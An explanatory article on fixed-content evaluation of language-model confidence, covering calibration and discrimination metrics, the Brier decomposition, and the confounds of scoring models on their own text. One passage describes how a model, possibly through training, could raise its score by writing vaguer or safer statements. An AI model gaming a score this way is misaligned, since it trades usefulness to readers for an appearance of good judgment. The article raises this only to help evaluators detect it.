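# Fixed-content evaluation of confidence in language models

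## What it means to score confidence on a fixed text

Fixed-content evaluation compares how well language models judge whether written statements are true. Every model receives the same finished text and assigns each sentence or claim a probability of being true. An evaluator then scores these probabilities against independent verdicts on the same statements. Because all the models rate the same statements, no model can score better by having written an easier or more accurate text.

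Confidence scores matter because language models write false statements, called hallucinations, as fluently as true ones. If each sentence had a reliable score, a reader could trust the high-scoring sentences and check the rest.

A model's confidence score for a text is called a *confidence tag*. Models usually give it on a scale from 0 to 10 or as a percentage, and evaluators convert it to a probability between 0 and 1. A tag can cover a whole answer, a sentence, or an atomic claim, which is a short statement containing one piece of information. One tag is enough for a one-word quiz answer but too coarse for a paragraph, which may contain both accurate and inaccurate claims. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations*, broke long answers into atomic claims and found that the models' confidence matched the facts less well for individual claims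 than for whole answers.

### Writing and tagging, or tagging alone

A model can tag a text with its confidence while writing it, or tag a text that already exists. *LoVeC*, by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, named these two settings in May 2025 and was published at ACL, a leading conference on language processing, in July 2026. The paper's method, also called LoVeC, uses reinforcement learning to train a model to append a confidence tag from 0 to 10 to each sentence it writes.

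In *free-form tagging*, the model receives a question and writes an answer, tagging each sentence before writing the next. In *iterative tagging*, the model receives an existing answer one sentence at a time and supplies only the tags. If $s_i$ is the $i$-th sentence, $c_i$ is its tag and $m$ is the model under test, free-form tagging produces the pairs $(s_i^{(m)}, c_i^{(m)})$ and iterative tagging produces the pairs $(s_i, c_i^{(m)})$. In the second case, $s_i$ has no superscript because the sentence doesn't depend on the model. Zhang and colleagues added the iterative setting because some users need tags on a text that nobody may alter, and because fixed content gives a consistent basis for comparing models.

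A *frozen text* is one that every model under test receives and none may change, and the *author model* is the model that wrote it. The *tagger* assigns the tags, and may be a model alone or a model together with a method for getting numbers out of it. One method in the LoVeC comparison, for example, has the model answer the question ten more times and uses the new answers' agreement with the original as the confidence score, rather than asking the model for a number. Each tag is compared with a *truth label*, a verdict on the sentence or claim reached without the tagger's help. A text's *base rate* is the share of its statements that are true.

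Zhang and colleagues adopt definitions from earlier work, using "uncertainty" for the spread of answers a model might give to a question and "confidence" for the model's certainty about one particular answer. A model can therefore be asked for its confidence in an answer it did not write. The answer's origin may still affect the tags. When the author model is also one of the taggers, it may have *self-knowledge*, meaning information about the correctness of its own answers that another model, seeing the same text, would lack. A prompt can also present a text as the tagger's own work or somebody else's, and this *apparent authorship* may differ from the real authorship.

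### Earlier evaluations on shared text

Machine translation has long had a similar arrangement called quality estimation, in which systems rate a translation without comparing it with a human reference translation. At WMT, a yearly conference where research groups compete on common translation tasks, every rating system scores the same translations. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) covers 16 language pairs, with output from around 20 translation systems for each. It compares 48 automatic raters, some of which did use a reference translation, by how well their scores agreed with human ratings. In its example, a system translates an Italian sentence meaning "We don't speak Italian" as "I don't speak Spanish!" and the translation gets a score of 25%. Some tasks rate individual words. *The JHU-Microsoft Submission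 for WMT21 Quality Estimation Shared Task* (2021) describes a task in which systems labelled each word of a given translation OK or BAD. WMT (2026) has continued the series. However, a quality score is not a probability of truth, so agreement with human raters does not establish that a score of 25% can be read as a 25% probability.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) study the probability that a model assigns to an answer being true. Their prompt shows the model a question and a proposed answer, then offers two options, (A) True and (B) False. The probability that the model assigns to (A), called P(True), measures its confidence without requiring it to write that confidence out. The models mostly judged their own answers, but in one experiment models of each size also judged answers from models of other sizes, which comes close to a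 fixed-content comparison.

A task at SemEval-2025, part of a recurring series of language-processing competitions, had 43 teams detect hallucinations in the same set of answers. The organisers wrote questions from Wikipedia pages, generated answers with 38 language models across 14 languages, and chose one answer per question. At least three annotators highlighted the parts of each answer that Wikipedia did not support. The teams' systems could give every character a probability of belonging to a hallucination, and the organisers compared these probabilities with the share of annotators who had highlighted that character. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (2026) reports on a later task in the series, for models that process images as well as text.

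### Two properties of good tags

Good tags have two separate properties. *Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the observed share of true statements: of all the sentences tagged 0.7, about 70% should be true. With $y = 1$ for a true statement and $y = 0$ for a false one, perfect calibration means

$$P(y = 1 \mid c = p) = p \quad \text{for every tag value } p.$$

*Discrimination* is how well the tags rank true statements above false ones. A tagger can be calibrated without discriminating, and vice versa. If two thirds of the sentences in a text are true, a tagger that gives every sentence a confidence of two thirds is calibrated on that text but useless for finding the errors. A tagger that gives 1.0 to every true sentence and 0.9 to every false one separates them perfectly, but greatly overstates the chance that the false sentences are true.

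A paragraph from Zhang and colleagues illustrates the measures. A LoVeC-trained model wrote it in answer to a question about Stiff Person Syndrome, a rare neurological disorder, and tagged its six sentences 8, 4, 8, 2, 7 and 9 out of 10. The table shows a paraphrase of each sentence and its tag divided by ten. The truth labels are for illustration. The two sentences with low tags are labeled incorrect, as in the paper, and the other four are assumed to be true.

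| Sentence | Tag $c_i$ | Label $y_i$ | $(c_i - y_i)^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It is a rare autoimmune disorder with muscle stiffness and painful spasms | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 2. A lack of dopamine in the brain causes it | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 3. It mainly affects the muscles of the trunk and limbs | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 4. Doctors commonly treat it with antibiotics against an underlying infection | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |
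| 5. Diagnosis often involves an antibody test and electromyography | 0.7 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 6. There is no cure, but several drugs help manage the symptoms | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |

The model wrote and tagged this paragraph in one pass, so the original is an example of free-form tagging. Once the six sentences are fixed, any other tagger can rate them too.

### Four scores

The **Brier score** is the mean squared difference between tag and truth label over $N$ statements:

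$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

The last column of the table adds up to 0.38, and dividing by six gives a Brier score of 0.063, where lower is better. A tagger that answers 9 for every sentence loses 0.01 on each of the four true sentences and 0.81 on each of the two false ones. Its losses total 1.66, for a Brier score of 0.277, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 5 every time.

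The Brier score rewards a tagger for stating the probability it actually holds. Suppose a statement is true with probability $q$ and the tagger answers $c$. The expected penalty is

$$q(1-c)^2 + (1-q)c^2 = (c-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is smallest at $c = q$. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. The remainder, $q(1-q)$, is out of the tagger's hands: it is largest when true and false are equally likely and vanishes when the outcome is certain. A low Brier score can therefore come from an easy set of statements. Kadavath and colleagues ran into this on arithmetic, coding and mathematical word problems, where their smaller models answered so badly that a P(True) near zero for every answer was enough for a very low score.

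**Expected calibration error**, or ECE, isolates calibration. The evaluator sorts the statements into $B$ bins of similar confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the share of true statements, $\text{acc}(b)$, and the mean tag, $\text{conf}(b)$, and averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of statements in bin $b$. This weighting compensates for bins of unequal size (*Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, 2026). Lower values are again better.

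Researchers choose the bins differently. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with equal numbers of predictions. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) traces this ambiguity to the original 2015 definition. The choice can greatly change the ECE. With one bin for each tag value, the six sentences give an ECE of 0.233. With a single bin for all six, the mean tag of 0.633 nearly matches the base rate of 0.667, and the ECE falls to 0.033. We can't learn much about the tagger from either figure, because ECE needs many statements per bin to be meaningful. A bin with one sentence can only have an observed share of 0 or 1, so even a perfectly calibrated tag of 0.7 would show a gap of at least 0.3.

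**AUROC**, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, isolates discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher tag than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,y_j=0}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[c_i > c_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[c_i = c_j]\Bigr)$$

The text contains $n_1$ true and $n_0$ false statements, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means chance. The example has four true and two false sentences, which form eight true-false pairs. The lowest tag on a true sentence is 0.7 and the highest on a false one is 0.4, so all eight pairs are ranked correctly and the AUROC is 1. A tagger that answers 9 for every sentence ties on every pair and gets 0.5.

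**Spearman correlation** also concerns order. The evaluator replaces the tags by their ranks $r_i$ and the truth labels by their ranks $t_i$, gives tied values their average rank, and computes the ordinary correlation between the two lists:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)(t_i - \bar t)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2 \,\sum_i (t_i - \bar t)^2}}$$

Spearman correlation runs from −1 to 1, and higher is better. It is used mainly with graded labels. In the LoVeC experiments, the fact-checking model rated each sentence from 0 for completely incorrect to 10 for completely correct, with scores in between for partly correct sentences. Spearman correlation can use these ratings directly, whereas AUROC would need a cut-off to split them into true and false. Zhang and colleagues therefore reported Spearman correlation alongside the Brier score and a version of ECE for graded labels.

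Spearman correlation works less well with true-or-false labels. It is 0.84 for the six sentences, even though the tags separate true from false perfectly, because the tags differ among the four true sentences and the labels do not. It is undefined for a tagger that gives every sentence the same tag, because the denominator is zero.

The next table scores four taggers on the same six sentences, with one ECE bin for each tag value.

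| Tagger | Brier | ECE | AUROC | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tags | 0.063 | 0.233 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| 9 throughout | 0.277 | 0.233 | 0.50 | undefined |
| Two thirds throughout | 0.222 | 0.000 | 0.50 | undefined |
| 10 if true, 9 if false | 0.270 | 0.300 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

By ECE alone, the original tags are no better than a constant 9, and the best of the four taggers is the one that always gives the base rate. *Achieving well-informed decision-making in drug discovery*, a calibration study from chemistry, calls calibration errors improper scores for a similar reason: they measure miscalibration but ignore how well the predictions separate one case from another. AUROC and Spearman correlation ignore miscalibration, so they give top or near-top scores to a tagger that puts 90% on false medical claims. The Brier score gets worse with either failing, but a score of 0.27 doesn't show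 which one a tagger has. The constant 9 and the tagger with the perfect ranking have Brier scores less than 0.01 apart.

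## Why confidence scores from free generation are hard to compare

When models write their own text, an evaluator scores each one on a different set of statements. Part of any difference between their scores then comes from the statements rather than the tags. This is easiest to see with the Brier score, which splits exactly into three parts, one of which depends only on the text.

### The three parts of the Brier score

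Suppose a tagger uses $K$ different tag values, $p_1, \dots, p_K$. Let $w_k$ be the share of statements that get the tag $p_k$, let $a_k$ be the share of those statements that are true, and let $\bar y$ be the base rate of the whole text. The earlier formula for the expected penalty applies to each group, with $p_k$ as the tag and $a_k$ as the chance of truth, so the mean penalty in group $k$ is $(p_k-a_k)^2 + a_k(1-a_k)$. Averaging over the groups gives

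$$\text{Brier} = \sum_k w_k(p_k-a_k)^2 + \sum_k w_k a_k(1-a_k).$$

Because the $a_k$ average to $\bar y$, the last sum equals $\bar y - \sum_k w_k a_k^2$. The mean of the squares is the square of the mean plus the variance, so $\sum_k w_k a_k^2 = \bar y^2 + \sum_k w_k(a_k-\bar y)^2$. Substituting this gives

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k(p_k-a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k w_k(a_k-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

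The steps follow a derivation in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026). The split dates to a 1973 paper by Murphy, according to Siegert's *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013).

*Reliability* is the squared gap between tags and observed truth, so lower is better, despite its name. *Resolution* is higher when the tags sort the statements into groups with different shares of true ones, and it is zero if every statement gets the same tag. *Uncertainty* is the score a tagger would get by always answering the base rate. A tagger beats that strategy only if its resolution exceeds its reliability.

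The split shows a difference between two taggers in the Stiff Person Syndrome example that had nearly the same Brier score. The tagger that always answers 9 has a reliability term of 0.054 and a resolution of 0. The tagger that answers 10 for true sentences and 9 for false ones has a reliability term of 0.270 and a resolution of 0.222. Uncertainty is 0.222 for both because they rated the same six sentences.

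A scale from 0 to 10 has only eleven possible tags, so the three parts add up exactly to the Brier score. With continuous probabilities, an evaluator has to put different tags into one bin, and Siegert notes that the parts may then no longer sum to the score. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the same three-part split to proper scores in general, so switching to another proper score doesn't avoid the uncertainty term.

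### A better score from a more accurate text

Imagine two models that know how accurate they are on average but have no idea which of their claims are wrong. Model A writes text that is 90% true and tags every claim 0.9. Model B writes text that is 70% true and tags every claim 0.7. Both are perfectly calibrated, so their reliability terms are zero, and constant tags have zero resolution. Only uncertainty remains:

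$$\text{Brier}_A = 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09, \qquad \text{Brier}_B = 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21.$$

Model A's score is less than half of Model B's, although neither set of tags would help a reader find an error.

On one frozen text, $\bar y$ is the same for every tagger. The uncertainty terms cancel, leaving

$$\text{Brier}_A - \text{Brier}_B = (\text{REL}_A - \text{REL}_B) - (\text{RES}_A - \text{RES}_B).$$

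If both models keep their usual tags on a frozen text that is 80% true, each is off by 0.1 and scores 0.17. On a frozen text that is 90% true, Model A scores 0.09 and Model B scores 0.13. The base rate of the frozen text can therefore still favour one model, but only because that model's tags better fit the claims that both models rated.

ECE has no uncertainty term and would be zero for both models on their own text. But more accurate models still get better ECE scores when confidence is consistently too high. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider a model that gives the same confidence $q$ to every answer and gets a share $a$ of them right. Its ECE is $|a-q|$. If two models always state 95% confidence, the one that is right 90% of the time has an ECE of 0.05, and the one that is right 70% of the time has an ECE of 0.25. Yang and colleagues found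 the same pattern when they compared pairs of real models on five sets of questions. The more accurate one model was relative to the other, the lower its relative ECE tended to be, with a correlation of −0.67 over 40 comparisons.

Reliability and resolution, like the uncertainty term, depend on what a model writes. Subtracting the uncertainty term from each Brier score would therefore not make scores comparable in general, although it would make Models A and B tie at zero.

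### A better ranking from an easier mix

Suppose a tagger can distinguish easy claims, 99% of which are true, from hard claims, 50% of which are true, but cannot distinguish claims within either group. It tags easy claims 0.99 and hard claims 0.50, so its tags are perfectly calibrated on any mix of the two.

Suppose a text has 100 easy and 100 hard claims. It then contains 149 true claims (99 easy and 50 hard) and 51 false ones (1 easy and 50 hard), which form 7,599 true-false pairs. The tagger ranks a pair correctly when the true claim is easy and the false one is hard, which happens in $99 \times 50 = 4{,}950$ pairs. It ties on $99 \times 1 + 50 \times 50 = 2{,}599$ pairs and gets the remaining 50 backwards. Counting ties as half,

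$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{4{,}950 + 0.5 \times 2{,}599}{7{,}599} = 0.82.$$

If the text has only hard claims, every tag is 0.50, so every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.50. The table shows the same tagger on four mixes.

| Easy / hard claims | Base rate | Uncertainty | Resolution | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 10% | 0.941 | 0.056 | 0.022 | 0.034 | 0.90 |
| 50% / 50% | 0.745 | 0.190 | 0.060 | 0.130 | 0.82 |
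| 10% / 90% | 0.549 | 0.248 | 0.022 | 0.226 | 0.59 |
| 0% / 100% | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.000 | 0.250 | 0.50 |

Subtracting uncertainty from the Brier score wouldn't make these rows equal, because resolution changes too. It is highest on the even mix, where the tagger's one skill is most useful. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) describes uncertainty as the total variance of the truth labels and resolution as the part of that variance that the tags account for. Resolution therefore can't exceed uncertainty, and both are small when a model writes almost nothing false.

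Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) argued in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* that AUROCs for separating an image classifier's right answers from its wrong ones cannot be compared across classifiers. Each classifier gets different images wrong, so the separation problem is different for each one. They accept the comparison in tasks where the items and labels are the same for every model, such as detecting images from outside a dataset. A frozen text also gives every model the same items and labels.

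Real language models show the effect too. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, compared seven models on school and university exam questions in English and 16 African languages, using the probability each model gave its chosen option as its confidence. The AUROC was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. On the tenth of English questions that 5,226 other models had most often got wrong, the AUROC fell to 0.54, below the African figure for all questions. Lower accuracy in the African languages did not cause the gap between them and English, which stayed the same when Grimbly randomly discarded correct English answers until accuracy matched. AUROC therefore depends on which questions make up the set, even though it does not depend on the base rate as such.

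Whether a model is underconfident or overconfident can depend on how hard the questions are. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports results on LifeEval, a question set with four levels of difficulty. On the easiest level, models stated 80.5% confidence on average and were right 92.0% of the time. Overconfidence grew as the questions got harder. A model with this pattern could look underconfident in a text full of safe claims and overconfident in one with riskier claims, even if it assigned confidence the same way in both.

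### Length, number of claims and vagueness

Longer answers tend to contain a larger share of errors. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) found that about 94.5% of the facts in 100-word biographies were correct, compared with 92.2% at 200 words and 90.5% at around 500. If a tagger gave every fact the correct average accuracy as its confidence, this drop alone would worsen its Brier score from 0.052 to 0.086. A system prompt that asks for short answers could therefore improve a model's confidence score. Length can also bias the truth labels, and *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) shows that AUROC becomes systematically misleading when the labels and the confidence method share such a bias.

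The number of claims also affects weighting and ECE. If an evaluator pools all claims, a model that writes ten claims about an obscure chemist and forty about a famous actor gives the actor four times the weight. Another model may write the same number about each. ECE also needs many claims per bin. Suppose a tagger gives every claim 0.7 and each claim independently has a 70% chance of being true. Its expected ECE is about 0.11 on ten claims and about 0.01 on a thousand, so a model that writes fewer claims looks worse calibrated.

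Vagueness has the opposite effect to length. "She was born on 4 March 1961" is easier to get wrong than "She was born in the twentieth century." If a model correctly estimates that the exact date has a 60% chance of being right, its expected penalty is $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$. If it correctly gives the vague version a 99% chance, its expected penalty is about 0.01. The model can therefore improve its score by being less specific, which makes the answer less useful to a reader who wanted the date.

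Training could teach a model to do this. In LoVeC, Zhang and colleagues use reinforcement learning that treats a sentence and its confidence tag as a single action, so a model can raise its reward by changing the sentence as well as the tag. They regard this freedom as useful, but they added a reward for informativeness and checked whether the trained models' answers had become shorter or less accurate. They found that neither had happened. Anyone comparing free-form scores needs a similar check, since a better score that comes from safer text could otherwise be mistaken for better judgment.

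### Correcting for accuracy: meta-d′ and M-ratio

Instead of freezing the text, evaluators can let every model write its own answers and correct the scores afterwards. Psychologists have long needed such a correction in research on metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, use the term metacognitive sensitivity for the ability to tell one's own right answers from wrong ones. People who are better at a task usually score higher on this measure, even if they are no better at judging themselves.

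The standard correction comes from signal detection theory, which describes choices between two alternatives. Take the task of deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative. The theory assumes that each sentence produces an internal signal of varying strength. The signals from positive sentences follow one bell curve and those from negative sentences follow another of the same width. The participant answers "positive" whenever the signal is above some threshold. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is called $d'$ ("d-prime"), and it measures skill at the task:

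$$d' = z(H) - z(F).$$

Here $H$ is the share of positive sentences that the participant calls positive, $F$ is the share of negative sentences that the participant calls positive, and $z$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With $H = 0.84$ and $F = 0.16$, $d'$ is about 2.

The participant also rates their confidence in each answer. *Meta-d′* is the value of $d'$ that an ideal observer would need in order to produce those ratings, where "ideal" means that the observer uses all of the signal when judging confidence. Dividing one by the other gives the *M-ratio*:

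$$M = \frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}.$$

An M-ratio of 1 means that the confidence ratings use all the information behind the answers. If $d'$ is 2 and meta-$d'$ is 1.5, the M-ratio is 1.5/2 = 0.75. The method assumes a two-way choice, bell curves of equal width, and confidence that draws on the same signal as the answer. Some extensions relax the equal-width assumption.

*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) reports M-ratios for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether sentences were positive or negative, whether they came from speech or writing, and whether they were missing a "the". Each model judged 20,000 sentences in the sentiment task and 10,000 in each of the others, and rated its confidence in each judgment from 1 to 5. M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so every model left some information unused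 when rating its confidence.

AUROC mostly followed skill at the task. Its rank correlation with $d'$ was 0.9 across the nine combinations of model and task. GPT-5 and DeepSeek each had similar M-ratios on all three tasks, while their AUROCs rose and fell with $d'$. Mistral had a higher M-ratio but a lower AUROC on speech versus writing than DeepSeek had on sentiment, though this comparison changes both the model and the task. When the researchers compared models on the same task, AUROC and M-ratio largely agreed. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against comparing AUROCs across tasks than against comparing the AUROCs of models that have answered the same questions.

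*Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) surveys other applications. Wang and colleagues turned multiple-choice questions into two-way choices to fit the method, and Trinh and colleagues used meta-d′ to help choose between models while answering. Reported M-ratios depend on how researchers measure confidence. They range from about 0.85 to 1.05 in studies that used token probabilities and from about 0.62 to 0.92 in studies that asked models to state their confidence as a number, though the studies also tested different models.

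### Open-ended answers and meta-I2r

M-ratio, the ratio of meta-d′ to $d'$, requires a task in which the model chooses between two given alternatives. Writing a biography, a medical explanation or an answer to an open-ended trivia question involves no such choice, so there is no $d'$ to measure. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, first applied M-ratio to open-ended trivia questions and later dropped it, for reasons set out in the July 2026 revision. A researcher can treat "correct" and "incorrect" as the two alternatives, but then $d'$ and meta-d′ both come from the same table of correctness against confidence, and their ratio is close to 1 whatever the model does. In Cacioli's data, the differences that remained between models almost perfectly tracked the relative widths of their confidence distributions for right and wrong answers (a rank correlation of 0.95), so they reflected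 a violated assumption rather than a difference in self-monitoring.

Cacioli replaced M-ratio with a measure from information theory, *meta-I2r*:

$$\text{meta-}I_{2r} = \frac{I(y;c)}{H(y)}.$$

The denominator, $H(y)$, is the entropy of correctness, which is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right before seeing its confidence score. The numerator is the mutual information between correctness and confidence, or how much the score reduces that entropy on average. The ratio is 0 when confidence is uninformative and 1 when it fully determines whether the answer is right. The ratio doesn't require a two-way choice or assume bell curves, but the evaluator must sort confidence into bins, and the result is too high in small samples. Cacioli estimated this excess by shuffling the confidence scores among the answers, then subtracted it.

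The study covered four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On 5,000 trivia questions, meta-I2r ranged from 0.151 for Gemma-2 to 0.300 for the base version of Llama-3. An earlier version of the paper reported that less accurate models had more informative confidence. Cacioli withdrew that finding after discovering that the automatic scorer had marked many correct answers wrong because they appeared in longer sentences. With better labels, the rank correlation between accuracy and meta-I2r was −0.80 on the trivia questions and 0.00 on a second question set.

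AUROC put these models in the same order on both question sets, so dividing by entropy made no practical difference to their ranking. It also doesn't remove the effect of the mix of easy and hard claims. The tagger from the table above has a meta-I2r of 0.47 when 90% of its claims are easy, 0.34 on the even mix and 0 on hard claims alone. Similarly, in Cacioli's results by subject, Gemma-2 scored 0.079 on science and technology and 0.275 on pop culture and entertainment. If one model writes mostly about chemistry and another mostly about film trivia, meta-I2r will not make their scores comparable.

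### Matching accuracy

In machine learning, Yang and colleagues tested two ways to compare models at equal accuracy. One keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. The other keeps every answer but gives the more accurate model's errors extra weight until its weighted accuracy equals the other model's. They also tried a version of fixed-content evaluation, in which both models rate a shared pool of their answers. The 120 comparisons were each between a small and a large model, or between one model with and without extended reasoning. In 72% of them, at least one of the three methods gave a different winner from ordinary ECE.

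Yang and colleagues recommend reweighting as the default because it uses all the data, and treat the shared pool as a diagnostic. But reweighting equalises only the share of correct answers, as the easy-and-hard tagger shows. Suppose its even mix of claims is reweighted so that accuracy falls from 74.5% to 50%, the level of the text with only hard claims. Its Brier score is then 0.17, compared with 0.25 on the hard claims, even though the tagger and its nominal accuracy are the same. Its ECE rises from zero to 0.17. Half of the claims tagged 0.50 were true in the original text, but only about a quarter are after reweighting, so a perfectly calibrated tagger now looks overconfident.

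Matching on difficulty would address this, but the measure of difficulty must hold for every model or language compared. Grimbly tried several adjustments on the same data. Keeping only the hardest English questions, so that English accuracy fell to the level of the African languages, nearly closed the AUROC gap. Comparing the languages within bands of equal English difficulty left 54% to 91% of the gap. Even within those bands, models were usually less accurate in the African languages, so Grimbly could not determine whether the remaining gap came from weaker confidence or harder questions. The difficulty scores came from English, and accuracy in English and in the African languages had a correlation of only 0.35 across questions.

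### When correction is enough

Correction is reasonable when all the models answer the same closed questions and the evaluator wants to know how well each one judges its own answers. M-ratio is suitable for two-way choices with thousands of trials. For other short answers, an evaluator can match accuracy in more than one way and trust a ranking that stays the same under all of them. Freezing the answers would change what is being measured, because most models would then be rating answers they did not give.

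These corrections can't be applied to free long-form text, because each model decides which claims to make, how many and how precisely, which leaves no shared list of questions to match. There is also no two-way choice from which to calculate $d'$, and no difficulty score for a claim that only one model has written. Comparing how well models tag sentences or claims in long answers therefore requires frozen text, so that every tagger judges the same claims. A tagger that knows more facts will still have an advantage.

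## Choosing, dividing and labelling the text

A frozen text gives every tagger the same statements, but an evaluator still has to choose those statements and decide which are true. Either decision can favour one tagger over another.

### Who writes the text

In the LoVeC comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained several versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and had them all tag answers written by the original model. One set of questions, WildHallu, covers people, places and things that came up in users' conversations with chatbots. The original model's answers to these questions averaged 134 words and a factuality of 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, which left plenty of errors to find. The original model also served as a baseline. Because it was rating its own writing, any self-knowledge could have helped it more than the trained versions.

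This arrangement allows comparisons only between versions of the same model. Zhang and colleagues also trained versions of Google's Gemma-2-9B-It, and their procedure takes the text from the base model of the versions being tested. On WildHallu, the Llama and Gemma versions trained with DPO, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse outputs, had Brier scores of 0.060 and 0.041. Those scores come from different texts, so they don't show that Gemma is the better tagger.

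Models from different companies have no common ancestor, so an evaluator comparing them can have an outside model write the text. No tagger then rates its own writing, but the outside model's style may still suit some taggers better than others. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that models' confidence in a correct answer depended on its wording. When a reference answer and an accepted alternative were worded differently, confidence was 0.152 higher on average for the reference wording. That wording matched the models' own correct answers in 77% of cases, compared with 18% for the alternative. A tagger may therefore be more confident throughout the text if the outside model phrases things as that tagger would.

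A strong outside author also makes few errors. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek Flash wrote 100 claims about 20 people. The evidence settled 88 of them, and only five were false. With so few false claims, the AUROC falls by 0.2 if a tagger moves just one of them from the bottom of its ranking to the top. At the same error rate, the model would have to write about 2,000 claims to produce 100 false ones.

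Errors are easier to collect from a weaker author, but current models may no longer make the same ones. Current models do still make errors. *GauntletScore* (2026) reports that the newest models from four leading companies had hallucination rates of 6.5% to 19.2% on an October 2026 leaderboard, even when given the source document.

Using a pool of author models gives a wider range of errors, and no tagger wrote all of the text it tags. But a tagger can score well by recognising which model wrote each claim. Suppose two models write 100 claims each, of which 90 are true for the first model and 60 for the second. A tagger that recognises their styles gives 0.9 to every claim by the first and 0.6 to every claim by the second. Its AUROC on the pooled claims is 0.70, without assessing the individual claims. Its AUROC on either model's claims alone is 0.50, so an evaluator who uses a pool should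 also calculate AUROC separately for each author.

The last option is to plant errors by changing names, dates or other details in accurate text. The evaluator can then set the base rate and knows the label of every altered statement. However, alterations can leave clues. If someone changes a birth year but not the stated age at death, a tagger can spot the contradiction without knowing anything about the person. Text that a model writes to order can contain other clues. In *ClaimDB* (2026), a set of machine-written claims about databases, some claims included terms from the databases' internal structure, which unintentionally helped the systems under test.

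### Controlled and natural errors

*Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?* (Heo et al., 2024) tests whether models can tell if an answer follows the user's instructions, such as a required number of words, rather than whether it is true. The test has controlled and natural versions. Programs checked the answers, so the labels did not depend on a judge's opinion.

For the Controlled version, GPT-4 wrote answers of matched length, some that followed the instructions and some that did not. Some of the wrong answers were plainly wrong and others only subtly so. Without matching, wrong answers might tend to be longer or shorter than right ones. If they were longer, a method could score well just by giving long answers low confidence. The Realistic version used the actual outputs of five models and did not match their lengths.

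The confidence methods performed worst on subtle errors. Signals from the models' internal activations helped somewhat but were still inadequate in more complex cases. The ranking of the methods also changed between versions, so the best method on controlled text was not reliably the best on natural text.

Controlled text tests whether a method can find errors when length gives no clue. But if wrong answers are longer in everyday use, a method that uses length to detect them is useful to readers, and only natural text can reveal this benefit. Controlled text also depends on the model that wrote it, since its "subtle" errors are simply those GPT-4 produced when prompted for subtle errors. A comparison meant to guide real use should therefore take its main result from natural text, and can use controlled text to help explain that result.

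### Sentences, claims and passages

Zhang and colleagues chose the sentence as their unit because sentences are easy to interpret and using them avoids splitting the text into atomic claims. But a sentence often contains several claims, so the choice of unit changes the base rate of true units. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of being true, a sentence with three claims has a 73% chance of being entirely true, and a passage with eighteen claims has only a 15% chance.

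The unit also changes the scores. Zhang and colleagues averaged the sentence tags and factuality ratings over each passage and scored the averages. For the DPO version of Llama on WildHallu, this improved the Brier score from 0.060 to 0.035 and the Spearman correlation from 0.60 to 0.73, with the same text and tags. Averaging lets a tag that is too high cancel one that is too low.

*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) found a similar effect in structured outputs such as matrices. Across more than 50 models, AUROC was significantly higher for whole lines, such as a row of a matrix, than for single entries. Passage scores and sentence scores are therefore not comparable, even on the same frozen text.

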